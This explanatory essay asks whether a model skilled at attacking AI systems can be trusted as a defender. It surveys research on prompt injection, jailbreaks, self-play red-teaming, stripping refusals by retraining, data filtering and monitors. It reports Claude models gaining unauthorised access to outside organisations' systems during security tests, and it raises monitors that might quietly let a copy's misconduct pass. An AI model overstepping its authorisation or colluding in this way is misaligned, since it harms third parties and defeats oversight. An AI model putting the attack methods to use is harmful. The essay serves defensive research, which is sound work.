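# Can a model that knows how to attack itself be trusted as a defender?

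## What it means for one model to hold both attack and defence skills

A large language model is a computer program that developers train to predict text from a very large body of writing, then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Some of these models can attack other systems, either by writing messages that trick another AI system into breaking its rules or by finding flaws that let intruders into software. Developers also rely on models for defence, which includes resisting such tricks, finding weaknesses before outsiders do, and watching other models for signs of harm. Specialists disagree about whether a defending model needs the attack skill, should lose it, or should be kept separate from it.

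*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) had a single model on every side of the same kind of attack. The study used agents, which are models that act through tools such as email, calendars and bank accounts. The attack was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or a file, to redirect it. For example, a user asks who is coming to an event, and the calendar entry contains an order to email a stranger. If the agent sends the email, the injection has worked.

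Their more successful method of finding injections uses three models. An attacker writes the hidden text, a target reads it while working on a task, and an evaluator reviews the exchange and scores from 1 to 10 how far the target complied. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, filled all three roles during the study, though it was the target in a separate test that used injections from another source. Its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds, were the same in each role, and only the text it was given differed.

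### Where the attack skill comes from

Attack skill is the ability to make an AI or computer system do what its owners forbid, whether or not the model ever uses it. A model acquires much of this skill in pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text from the web, from code and from scientific papers. That text includes security advisories, textbooks on network defence and accounts of old frauds, and by learning to predict them well, the model learns much of what they describe. Most of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both protection and harm. For example, an explanation of how intruders exploit a flaw also shows the owner what to fix. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its account of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 that "all security capabilities are dual use".

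A model's skill at attacking comes partly from reading about attacks and partly from general reasoning. To write a good injection, a model has to work out what the target is trying to do, guess which instruction would look natural at that moment, study the reply when the attempt fails, and revise. A model that improves at reasoning in general tends to improve at this as well. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) found that more capable models were both better attackers and harder to attack. They also found that scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy tracked attacking success more closely than scores in science and engineering. A developer who only wants a more capable assistant therefore also gets a better attacker, and usually one that is harder to attack.

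Some developers deliberately train models to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model built for red-teaming, which means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. OpenAI trained it by self-play, in which attacker and defender learn by competing against each other. GPT-Red earned reward for causing a genuine failure, such as a successful injection, while a group of defending models earned reward for resisting and still finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped earning reward and GPT-Red had to find new ones. OpenAI used separate models for the two sides, while other researchers have a single model alternate between them.

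After pretraining, developers usually add refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. This changes what the model does with its skill but leaves most of the skill intact. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes refusals and the filters that screen requests as "behavioral layers on top of knowledge the model still has". Models with safety training typically refuse to take part in red-teaming, so Panfilov and colleagues first retrained 22 models on about 1,500 harmful examples to stop the refusals. That few examples could hardly have taught a model how to manipulate another one. More likely, they removed its habit of declining to use a skill it already had.

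Two other techniques target the knowledge itself. Data filtering keeps chosen material out of the pretraining text, so the model never learns it. Unlearning changes a trained model with the aim of removing chosen knowledge.

### Ability and disposition

A model that cannot write an attack and a model that declines to write one may give the same answer to the same request. They differ in ability, which is what a model can do, but in this case they share a disposition, which is what a model tends to do in a given situation. Philosophers often use "disposition" more broadly and treat abilities as one kind of disposition. But the paper *Are Abilities Dispositions?* notes that some dispositions, such as a vase's fragility, are not abilities, and that a person keeps an ability such as speaking French even when not using it. A model likewise keeps its attack skill while it answers questions about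 recipes.

The attackers in the prompt-injection study show the two coming apart. Some refused the job. Others returned a properly formed injection whose text warned the target that it was malicious and not to trust it, which Hofer and colleagues call a "self-disclosing injection". A model that does this has evidently understood the assignment. When the researchers described the work differently and changed how the evaluator scored replies, fewer attempts failed in these ways, although nobody had touched the weights. A prompt can also hand a model a persona, the character it speaks and acts as, and the persona may bring its own tendencies with it. (Training sets a persona too, usually that of a helpful assistant.)

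The idea that one skill can serve opposite ends is very old. Aristotle observes in *Metaphysics* that heat can only heat, whereas medical skill can produce both disease and health. He reasons that understanding a thing includes understanding its absence, so anyone who knows what health is also knows what it would take to remove it.

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates takes a similar idea to an absurd conclusion. He argues that the best guard of a camp is the one best able to steal a march on the enemy, that a good keeper of anything is a good thief, and that the just man, being good at keeping money, is therefore a thief. The last step is wrong because it moves from what a man can do to what he is. People confuse ability with character in AI models too, and they do it in both directions, treating a capable attacker as malicious or a polite refusal as proof that there is nothing to worry about.

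Ability and disposition also require different evidence. One working attack shows that a model can attack, but a failure to attack is weak evidence that it can't, because the model may have been declining. Establishing a disposition takes many observations across many situations, and the situations that matter most are often ones the tester did not think of.

### Three defending jobs

"Defender" covers at least three kinds of work, and attack skill plays a different part in each.

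A model may have to resist attacks on itself. Apart from injections, the main threat is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its refusal training forbids. The user is normally the attacker in a jailbreak, whereas in the injections described so far the user is a victim and the attacker is whoever planted the text. Injections are hard to resist because the model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of a fetched web page as one continuous sequence, with only special markers to show which part is which. The model has to obey some parts of that sequence and only read the rest.

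Resisting an injection takes steadiness rather than skill at writing attacks. Recognising the injection is not enough, since *The Model Knows Better* (2026) reports that a model that has followed an injection will usually reject the same text when asked to judge it. Another model's attack skill can still help by supplying practice material, as when OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. The resisting model must also remain useful. Over-refusal, or declining harmless requests because they look harmful, can make a model seem robust when it is only doing less.

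The second job is to attack a system to find weaknesses for others to repair. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an attacker that OpenAI built to target the browser agent in its ChatGPT Atlas product. The attacker proposes an injection, a simulator shows how the browser agent would react, including the agent's reasoning, and the attacker revises the injection before committing to a final version. When the attacker finds a new class of attack that works, OpenAI trains the agent against it and adjusts the safeguards around the agent. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes Anvil, an Anthropic system that uses Claude to search for jailbreaks in Anthropic's own models and to design better safeguards.

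A red-teaming model must be willing to attack to be useful, but it should attack only what the owner has agreed to and hand over what it finds. The model often can't verify that agreement, because an honest security tester and an attacker claiming to be one can type the same words. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful work in such cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. It expects to block penetration testing and similar requests to Fable 5 until it has better ways of limiting access to people it knows are acting properly.

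However, it allows some searching for software flaws, because defenders need it, while aiming to block models from automatically writing exploits (working code that takes advantage of a flaw) or finding flaws that no other widely available model could find. The attack skill needed to find weaknesses therefore depends on whether the model's owner wants a list of suspect lines of code or a demonstration that someone can get in.

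A monitor, by contrast, is a model or classifier (a program that sorts its input into categories) that reviews another model's outputs, reasoning or actions and flags harm. The evaluator in the prompt-injection study did something similar, although its scores guided the attacker. A monitor needs to recognise an attack or a harmful act, and whether that requires the ability to produce one is disputed. It also needs a sensible threshold for flagging. Anthropic sets its classifiers with what it calls a "safety margin", blocking some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

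A monitor that is itself a language model can also be attacked through the text it reviews. If a transcript contains a prompt injection, the monitor reads it too, so it has to resist the injection as well as judge the transcript.

Self-monitoring means monitoring by the same model, a copy of it, or a detector that reads its internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) studies detectors of the third kind, which look for signs of prompt injection. These detectors cannot write attacks, so the attack skill needed to test them has to come from elsewhere. The attacks used in testing had been strengthened to work better against each model.

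### What trust has to cover

Trusting a model as a defender means expecting it to keep defending when something pushes it to do otherwise. Good behaviour in the absence of such pressure is weak evidence that it will. OpenAI says it wants users to be able to trust its browser agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend", which is a fair comparison up to a point. Competence is a matter of ability, but the rest of what people want from such a colleague is a matter of disposition, and they want that disposition to hold when someone is trying to get around it.

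The most familiar pressure comes from hostile users and from outsiders who plant text for the model to find. They can change only what the model reads. A common approach is the role-play jailbreak, which gives the model a character or job in which the forbidden act seems fitting. Researchers usually measure resistance by the attack success rate, but they count it in different ways. Hofer and colleagues report the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's action, and separately the share in which at least one of four attempts succeeds. Panfilov and colleagues count an attack as successful if any of up to 25 tries works.

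If a single try at an attack succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. An attack that works one time in twenty has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in twenty tries. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from failures and some targets resist every attempt, but a low success rate per try is clearly not enough to protect against someone who can keep trying.

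Someone who can retrain a model's weights puts a different kind of pressure on it. This could be anyone if the developer has published the weights, or a thief if it has not. Retraining can replace the model's disposition to refuse, so how reliably it originally refused matters much less than what it can do once it stops refusing. Trust in a model with strong attack skills therefore depends partly on keeping its weights from people who would misuse them. OpenAI gives a reason of this kind for keeping GPT-Red separate from the models it releases.

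A model with attack skills can also do harm without an adversary, because it may misjudge its situation or pursue something its owners do not want. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The models were deliberately run without their usual cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed the incidents partly to the company's own operational security. It also identified two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

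These models had been given an attacking task, and they continued it against systems whose owners had never agreed to take part, though nobody had jailbroken them or retrained them to misbehave. That kind of mistake at least leaves a trail. A monitor could deliberately let a harmful act through just by not reporting it, and to an observer this would look the same as an honest failure to notice.

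## Three views on attack skill in a defending model

Some researchers think a good defender needs attack skill. Others think developers should keep it out of the model altogether. A third group would keep it in the developer's wider system but out of the defender that the public uses.

Most of these positions come from work on narrower problems, such as toxic speech, prompt injection, or biology that might help someone make a weapon. The arguments for them apply to attack skill in general to varying degrees, and the positions conflict partly because they concern different skills.

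### The skill is needed

The case for a defender with attack skill combines a point about training with a point about recognition:

1. A model learns to resist attacks by training on attacks.
2. Attackers keep inventing new attacks, so a fixed list goes stale.
3. The defender therefore needs a steady supply of new attacks aimed at its current weaknesses, and the same model can write them.
4. A model also has to recognise harm before it can refuse it, and it cannot recognise what it has no idea of.
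5. Conclusion: a good defender needs attack skill.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) objects to the usual sequence, in which developers finish a model, attackers find ways into it, and developers retrain it to close the holes, by which time the attackers have moved on. Each side also overfits to a fixed opponent. An attacker trained against a frozen model gets good at exploiting that model's quirks, and a defender trained on a fixed list of attacks gets good at stopping those attacks. If both learn together, as GPT-Red and its defenders did, neither has a fixed opponent to overfit to.

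OpenAI retrained its Atlas browser agent because of a newly discovered class of prompt injections, which no earlier list of attacks could have included.

Liu and colleagues also have a theoretical reason for keeping both sides learning. They treat attack and defence as a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They prove that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own play, the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt. "Safe" here means that the model scoring the game rates the answer as safe. They acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice, but the proof still gives them a goal to train towards, and they argue that freezing either side loses the guarantee.

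These reasons show that the defender needs a source of new attacks, but not that it has to write them itself. Liu and colleagues have one model play both sides in their system, Self-RedTeam, in large part because training one model takes fewer resources than training two. Someone could accept everything they say about stale lists and still get the attacks from a different model.

The reason to put attack skill in the defending model itself is that it could help the model recognize attacks. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about toxic speech in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They start from other researchers' finding that safety training bypasses whatever in a model produces toxic text and does not erase it. They suggest strengthening the model's knowledge of toxicity so that it can better tell when its own output is toxic. They point out that people often give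 offence without meaning to because they don't know the many ways in which a remark can be offensive.

Their more technical version of the argument is that a language model has to represent more concepts than it has room to keep apart, so a concept that is rare in the training text tends to share space with unrelated ones. Suppressing it later will damage those concepts too. More examples should make the concept more distinct and therefore easier to suppress. Li and colleagues therefore added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, to some of their models' pretraining text.

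Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) agree in *Safety Pretraining* that a model should learn about harmful things, but they would show it little of the raw material. They compare this to schooling, where adults first shelter children from violence and injustice, then introduce these subjects in a setting where someone can explain them. They had a language model rewrite harmful web pages as lessons and conversations that explain what is wrong, and they turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and says why. They argue that "removing risk isn't the same as building robustness", because a model that has never seen unsafe patterns has not learned how to respond to them.

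This does not establish the conclusion, because a model can know about an attack without being able to carry it out. A lesson on fraud can teach a model what a phishing email is for and how to spot one without making it much good at writing one. The gap between knowing and doing is large for software exploits but small for toxic speech, since anyone who knows what an insult sounds like can more or less produce one. A model could learn that a certain kind of program is dangerous long before it could write a working example. Maini and colleagues therefore support a weaker claim than the argument needs, that a defender must have some idea of what attacks are like. Li and colleagues studied a case in which the weaker and stronger claims are hard to tell apart.

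Nobody in this camp denies that the skill is dangerous. Liu and colleagues say that someone could use the attacks their method generates against less secure models. They think the benefit is worth the risk, because developers have to find weaknesses before they can build robust defences.

### The skill is a liability

Those who would remove the skill start from the same fact about safety training that Li and colleagues start from. Their argument goes like this:

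1. Pretraining gives a model whatever abilities its text can teach, including harmful ones.
2. Refusal training changes when the model uses an ability and leaves the ability in the weights.
3. A jailbreak can get past the refusals, and a little retraining can strip them away.
4. An attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once.
5. Nobody can get out of a model an ability that it does not have.
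6. Conclusion: developers should keep dangerous abilities out of the model instead of relying on it to refuse.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, reach this conclusion by examining the usual safeguards and finding weaknesses in each. Users can bypass a model's refusals with prompts or remove them by retraining. Unlearning alters the model's internal workings, but a few steps of adversarial retraining tend to bring the knowledge back. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can also screen inputs and outputs, but people have found easy jailbreaks for those screens too. Rathi and Radford attribute these weaknesses to the fact that, once pretraining has produced an ability, later training mostly determines how easily people can use it. They therefore propose filtering the pretraining data instead.

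The argument is strongest when the developer publishes the weights, the case that *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) addresses. The developer cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them, and anyone with a copy can retrain it. O'Brien and colleagues say that attackers could consistently undo the existing protections against tampering within several hundred steps of retraining, often fewer. They quote a description of the protective training as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. They hypothesize that a model that never learned the dangerous material would take an attacker much more work, because the attacker would have to teach it the subject.

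"The WMDP Benchmark" also aims to get rid of dangerous knowledge, but after the model has learned it. It presents a set of test questions that stand in for knowledge useful to weapon-makers, along with an unlearning method called RMU. As Rathi and Radford describe it, RMU retrains a model so that its internal representations of the unwanted material line up with a random direction, while its other representations stay close to what they were. RMU's designers and the advocates of filtering disagree about when to remove the knowledge, but they all think that training a model to refuse is not enough if the knowledge remains intact.

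#### What repeated attempts do to a low failure rate

The premise about repeated attempts is easy to underrate now that the best failure rates look tiny. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, or one in 2,000. With that figure as *p*, the chance of failure on each attempt, the formula for repeated tries, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, gives the attacker these chances over *n* attempts:

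| Number of attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds, if *p* = 0.05% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% |
| 100 | about 5% |
| 1,000 | about 39% |
| 10,000 | about 99.3% |

The attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once after about 1,390 attempts, a small number for a program that writes its own attacks. To keep that chance below 1 per cent over 10,000 attempts, a developer would need a failure rate of about one in a million, roughly 500 times lower than in the example.

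This is an illustration, not a forecast, because it assumes that the attempts are independent. OpenAI's figure is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts in a set of test environments, so it does not show whether the failures are spread out or concentrated in a few situations. If the model always failed in one of 2,000 situations and never failed in the others, the average failure rate would still be 0.05 per cent. Repeated attempts in the same situation would not help an attacker, who would succeed only by finding the one where the model fails.

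Attackers share what works, which pushes the real numbers up, but companies ban accounts and fix holes, and many attackers are less skilled than GPT-Red, which pushes them down. The figure also concerns agents that follow planted instructions, so it is not an estimate of how often a jailbreak would draw out dangerous knowledge.

#### The reply about recognition

Rathi and Radford argue that a model can decline to discuss a subject it doesn't understand, as long as it can tell that the subject is one it doesn't know. This is their response to the objection that a model must know about harm to refuse it well. They removed medicine from their models' training as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A person with no medical training is a fair comparison, because they can usually tell that a question is medical and send the questioner to a doctor.

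Rathi and Radford don't think that this contradicts the work on toxic speech. An abusive post consists mostly of ordinary words that the model has seen in other settings, so the model has to understand how the writer is using them. A question about an unfamiliar branch of science contains terms that the model has hardly met, and it can use their strangeness as a signal. But a model that relies on strangeness can't make fine distinctions within the subject it lacks, as they acknowledge. It may be able to refuse the whole subject, which is enough for a public assistant. A monitor may need to tell a dangerous procedure from a routine one in the same laboratory, and ignorance seems to be a handicap for that.

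The premise that nobody can extract knowledge a model lacks also needs a qualification. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or if the model could look it up with a search tool. The whole system, including its tools, may therefore have knowledge that the model's weights lack.

A larger difficulty is that attack skill is only partly a body of facts. Much of what a model knows about dangerous viruses comes from text on that subject, which a filter can find. Knowledge of software exploits is perhaps similar, though it is very hard to separate from ordinary programming. But Panfilov and colleagues found that the ability to talk another model into misbehaving rises with general capability, and no developer will leave out all the text from which a model learns to reason or to understand people. The argument for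 removal is therefore much stronger for knowledge about weapons than for skill at writing jailbreaks and injections, which a capable model will probably have whatever its developer leaves out.

### The skill belongs elsewhere in the system

Some researchers accept the premise that defences come from attacks and also the premise that a model with attack skill is dangerous. They avoid having to choose by asking where the skill should be:

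1. Training a robust defender takes strong and varied attacks.
2. A model that is very good at writing such attacks is dangerous in the wrong hands.
3. A defender can learn from attacks that another model, or a separate part of the same model, has written.
4. A developer can control who uses that other model or part.
5. Conclusion: the developer's system needs attack skill, but the deployed defender does not.

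OpenAI makes this argument about GPT-Red. Human red-teamers cannot write attacks in the volume and variety that training requires, so the company built a model to do it. OpenAI deliberately trained malicious abilities into GPT-Red. It says that keeping the model separate from its products keeps those abilities away from adversaries, while the products still become more robust.

Roland and colleagues propose training a model so that each kind of sensitive knowledge collects in its own module, which the developer can switch on for one user and off for another. Companies that vet their users usually grant or deny access to a whole model, so a user gets either everything the model can do or a model that is weaker across the board. But a vetted biosecurity laboratory might need advanced virology and none of the other sensitive material. With separate modules, the developer could give a trusted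 defender sensitive knowledge that the public model lacks.

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for separating attacker and defender that is unrelated to misuse, which is that a model makes a poor opponent for itself. If the two roles share weights, any adjustment that improves one also alters the other. Training may then settle into a state in which the roles are consistent with each other and the attacks no longer put the defender under pressure. La Malfa and colleagues therefore freeze the underlying model and train a separate adapter, a small set of additional weights, for each role.

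They also question how reassuring Liu and colleagues' proof is. A defender that refuses every request is safe but useless, yet it can satisfy the conditions for an equilibrium, at least against a sufficiently hostile attacker. Liu and colleagues add a reward for answering harmless requests when they train their models, so the objection applies more to the proof's guarantee than to the aim of their training.

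The two reasons for separation are independent. If a model trained just as well against itself, La Malfa and colleagues' argument would fail, but OpenAI's worry about adversaries would remain. OpenAI would have less reason to keep GPT-Red apart if nobody ever misused a model, but that wouldn't answer the complaint about weak opponents. The adapters do little to prevent misuse, because both roles share the same frozen model and everything it learned in pretraining.

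The claim that the deployed defender does not need the skill is also easy to overstate. GPT-5.6 is a very capable general model and can surely write some attacks of its own. Keeping GPT-Red separate withholds only the additional skill that OpenAI trained into it, though that may be most of what matters. The attacker also becomes worth stealing, since a model that can break nearly every other model its developer has tested it against would be very useful to a criminal. And vetting works only as well as the developer can distinguish applicants who deserve access from those who only appear to.

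Separating the attacker from the defender also leaves the point about recognition unanswered. A defender trained on another model's attacks learns only about the attacks that model came up with. When it meets an unfamiliar attack in deployment, it has to work out what is happening by itself. If that takes attack skill, its training will fall short when it most needs help. But the defender loses little from the separation if it only has to be steady about whose instructions to follow, which seems more likely for injections.

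### Where the views agree

Some people in each of the three camps believe that refusal training leaves dangerous abilities in place. Li and colleagues conclude that developers should make the knowledge more distinct so that they can control it better. Rathi and Radford conclude that the model should never learn it, and Roland and colleagues would put it where a developer can cut it off. They differ largely because they have different attackers in mind. Better control helps against a user who can only type prompts, but it helps much less against someone who has the weights and can retrain the model until the control is gone. A company that keeps its model on its own servers and one that releases the weights could therefore reasonably make opposite choices about the same knowledge.

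Liu et al. and Rathi and Radford both call the current routine of attack and repair "cat-and-mouse". Liu et al. want the defender to learn as fast as the attacker, while Rathi and Radford want to leave nothing for the attacker to obtain.

The camps also agree that someone has to attack models to test their defenses. O'Brien and colleagues, who want models to be ignorant, tested their own by retraining them on the material they had filtered out. A filter can't be relied on until someone has tried to defeat it. The dispute is therefore mostly about models that resist attacks on themselves and models that monitor others, and hardly about red-teaming, which plainly takes attack skill.

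Few of these researchers would trust a single safeguard, either. O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining filtering with other defences, as do Rathi and Radford. OpenAI uses GPT-Red alongside human testers, layers of safeguards and live monitoring.

Some of the positions overlap. Maini and colleagues filter their data before they add the rewritten lessons. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company might offer the public a filtered model and keep a fully capable one for people it trusts, which is a form of separation. A developer could, without contradiction, filter out weapons knowledge, train against a separate attacker, and still teach the defender in general terms what attacks look like. Whether that combination would be wise depends on factual questions that none of the arguments can settle by itself.

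### The questions in dispute

1. **Does recognising harm require knowing how to cause it?** If it does, a filtered model will make a poor monitor, and training on another model's attacks may not be enough. If a general acquaintance with harm is enough, the strongest reason for putting attack skill inside the defender disappears.

2. **Does a model that trains in both roles defend better than one that trains against a separate attacker?** Liu and colleagues and La Malfa and colleagues disagree about this directly. Cost comes into it too, since a single model might win on price while losing on quality.

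3. **Does practice at attacking change how a model behaves elsewhere?** The argument for a skilled defender takes for granted that a model can practise attacks and remain the same in other work. If the practice alters its character, a developer would have a reason for separation even if no outsider ever got near the model.

4. **How easily can someone turn a defending model to attack by giving it a role?** A model that attacks whenever its instructions describe it as a red-teamer may do the same for anyone who can write such instructions. The easier this is, the more it matters which skills the model has.

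5. **Can developers remove dangerous knowledge for good?** The argument for removal needs the knowledge to stay away when someone retrains the model, and it needs the loss not to spread to useful abilities nearby.

6. **Can developers keep attack skill in a detachable module, a separate model or vetted hands?** Separation fails if the skill leaks into the rest of the model, if thieves get the attacker, or if the wrong people pass the vetting.

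7. **Can a model monitor copies of itself?** A copy understands the attacks that the original could devise, which ought to help. It may also share the original's blind spots, or be willing to let the original's misconduct pass.

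## Does recognising harm require knowing how to cause it?

Two experiments on small language models had seemingly opposite results because the models had to recognise different things. In one, models that had read a large amount of online abuse became less abusive after correction than models that had read almost none. In the other, a model that had learned very little medicine was better at learning to refuse medical questions than a model that knew the subject. A model can recognise a subject while knowing little about it, but spotting a harmful use of ordinary material probably takes some acquaintance with that harm. The evidence that it also takes skill at causing the harm is much weaker.

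### Models that read abuse

Li and colleagues trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, from scratch on mixtures of clean text from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and toxic text from 4chan. They added 4chan posts in steps of 5 percentage points, from none up to 25 per cent of the total, and trained two models on each mixture. They kept the amount of clean text constant, so a shortage of it could not explain a bad result.

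Before any correction, the models' output grew more toxic as the share of 4chan posts rose to 20 per cent. Li and colleagues then tried several ways of correcting it. The most effective was steering, which means finding the direction in a model's internal activations that goes with toxic text and pushing the activations away from it while the model writes. An automatic tool scored the output for toxicity from 0 to 100. These are the results on prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of harmless and toxic statements about minority groups:

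| Correction | Clean text only: toxicity | Clean text only: loss | With 10% 4chan: toxicity | With 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so a higher figure means more damage to its general ability. Strong steering did more damage to the model trained on 4chan, which makes the bottom row a somewhat unfair comparison. Medium steering of that model and strong steering of the clean one give similar losses (2.85 and 2.88), so comparing those two is fairer. The 4chan model still does much better, at 8.2 against 19.8.

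On a second set of prompts, however, the same comparison gave 14.3 for the 4chan model and 13.3 for the clean one, so the advantage disappeared. Under weak steering, the 4chan model still did better on those prompts, at 20.1 against 24.8. The benefit also depended on the method of correction. Including 10 per cent 4chan posts barely helped ordinary fine-tuning on good answers (39.3 without them, 37.6 with them), but it helped training on pairs of better and worse answers much more (38.9 without, 27.5 with). Toxicity after steering was lowest at 10 per cent and rose again beyond that.

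To test their explanation, that extra examples make a concept more distinct and so easier to suppress, Li and colleagues first trained a toy network that had to fit 12 features into four internal dimensions. For each feature *i* they measured its entanglement, which is its greatest overlap with any other feature:

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, taken over every other feature *j*

Here *v*ᵢ is the unit vector that represents feature *i* inside the network. An entanglement of 1 means that another feature lies along the same line, so changing either one also changes the other. As a rare feature became more common in the training data, its entanglement fell towards the average.

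Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, detected toxicity more accurately in a full-sized model trained with 25 per cent 4chan data than in one trained on clean text. The average difference was only about one percentage point, but the 4chan model had more components in which the probes did especially well, and steering works through those components.

Models trained on more 4chan data were also better at classifying statements as toxic, which is the experiment's most direct evidence that exposure to toxic text helps a model recognise it. This does not show that a model must be able to produce abuse to recognise it, because the models learned both from the same posts. Evidence that the benefit extends to jailbreaks is weak. With strong steering, an automated attack succeeded on 46 per cent of 200 harmful prompts against the clean model and 38.5 per cent against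 the 4chan model. The 15-prompt difference could be chance, and without steering the attack succeeded on at least 80 per cent of prompts against both models.

### Models that never learned medicine

Rathi and Radford effectively ran the reverse experiment, using models with 1.8 billion weights. In their most thorough version, they replaced the medical words in the pretraining text with a blank marker. They then taught the models to chat, and finally trained them to give one-sentence refusals to common health questions while answering general requests normally. A model that generalised correctly would refuse new health questions and still help with everything else.

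The model that had never seen the medical words refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other requests. This is surprising if a model has to understand a danger to refuse it. But when Rathi and Radford left the medical words visible and only stopped the model from learning to predict them, it refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. When they removed whole documents, the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Removing knowledge from a model can therefore make refusal easier or harder to teach, depending on the method.

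They also tested recognition separately from refusal, again using probes. Probes on the filtered models could tell medical words from other words nearly as well as probes on the unfiltered model, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Telling neurology from infectious disease was another matter, and there the filtered models struggled. They had apparently learned where medicine begins, and little about what lies inside it. (One of them stated that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".)

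The refusal test was also easy because its questions were the sort that people type into a search engine when they feel ill, and nobody had tried to disguise their subject. A model that reliably refuses them might still fail to recognise a medical question that someone had deliberately disguised.

### Propensities and knowledge

A similar conflict had come up in 2025. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering training text worked well against knowledge related to biological weapons, while Li and colleagues and Maini and colleagues found that filtering out toxic or harmful text could make a model harder to keep safe. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that both findings were right because they concerned different things. In their account, exposure to harmful text helps a model resist propensities that take no precise knowledge, such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests. Exposure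 does not help with precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training text, which a filter can keep out. They call this speculation, and their own experiments tested only knowledge, using multiple-choice questions about biology.

The suggestion would explain why toxicity is so hard to filter. Abuse consists mostly of ordinary words, so a model trained on data with the insults removed still has the words to produce them. The filter does, however, remove the examples from which the model could have learned what people find insulting. By contrast, a model can't easily reconstruct a laboratory procedure from everyday English if the details were never in its training data.

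Maini and colleagues' results fit the propensity side. They trained each model further on school maths problems, since harmless training of this kind can weaken a model's refusals, and then measured the share of harmful requests that succeeded. The model trained on unfiltered web text complied with 38.8 per cent. Training on only the safest pages raised this to 43.8 per cent. Adding their rewritten versions of harmful pages lowered it to 33.6 per cent, then adding the refusal dialogues lowered it to 25.1 per cent and adding moral lessons to 20.0 per cent.

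The safest pages were also a narrower selection of the web, so lost variety may partly explain the increase from 38.8 to 43.8 per cent. Each ingredient was added to the previous ones, so its separate effect can't be worked out from the figures. Even so, the improvement came without returning the worst material in its raw form, which suggests that a defender might learn what an attack looks like from descriptions, without training on thousands of working attacks.

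Research on chatbots that learn toxic behaviour during later fine-tuning supports the same conclusion. *Optimus* (2025) found that filtering toxic conversations out of the fine-tuning data left enough of them to do damage, and that adding corrective conversations worked significantly better than filtering alone. The method did not reduce toxicity enough in LLaMA-2, partly because the classifiers missed many of the toxic conversations.

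Removing knowledge from a model seems to make it safer by making it less able, without improving its judgement. *SoSBench* (2025) tested models on hazardous requests that require specialist scientific knowledge to answer. Unlearning biology and chemistry made the models slightly safer, mostly because they had become worse at biology. In a separate analysis of five models, *SoSBench* found that they typically knew how to answer the requests they refused, but this gives little evidence about whether the refusals depended on that knowledge.

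The hypothesis is less useful for attack skill in general, which is only partly a body of facts and does not fit neatly into either category. It also concerns what a developer can suppress, while a defender needs to recognise harm. For recognising harm, it seems more helpful to ask whether the harm is evident from the subject of a request or only from how someone intends to use the answer.

### Refusing a subject and spotting a disguise

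Suppose an employee's assistant reads an email that asks the company to send a supplier's next payment to a new bank account. The email reads like a routine request, but it is fraud if someone other than the supplier sent it. A model that had never read about this kind of fraud would have no reason to treat the email differently from other payment requests. A model that had read about it would know to check with the supplier first, even if it were bad at writing such emails itself.

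A dangerous experiment may share most of its terms with a routine one, in which case a filtered model that relies on unfamiliar words would get no warning. The failure to separate neurology from infectious disease is a bad sign for filtered models as monitors, because those two fields are quite far apart and use different vocabularies, so they should be easier to separate than the two experiments.

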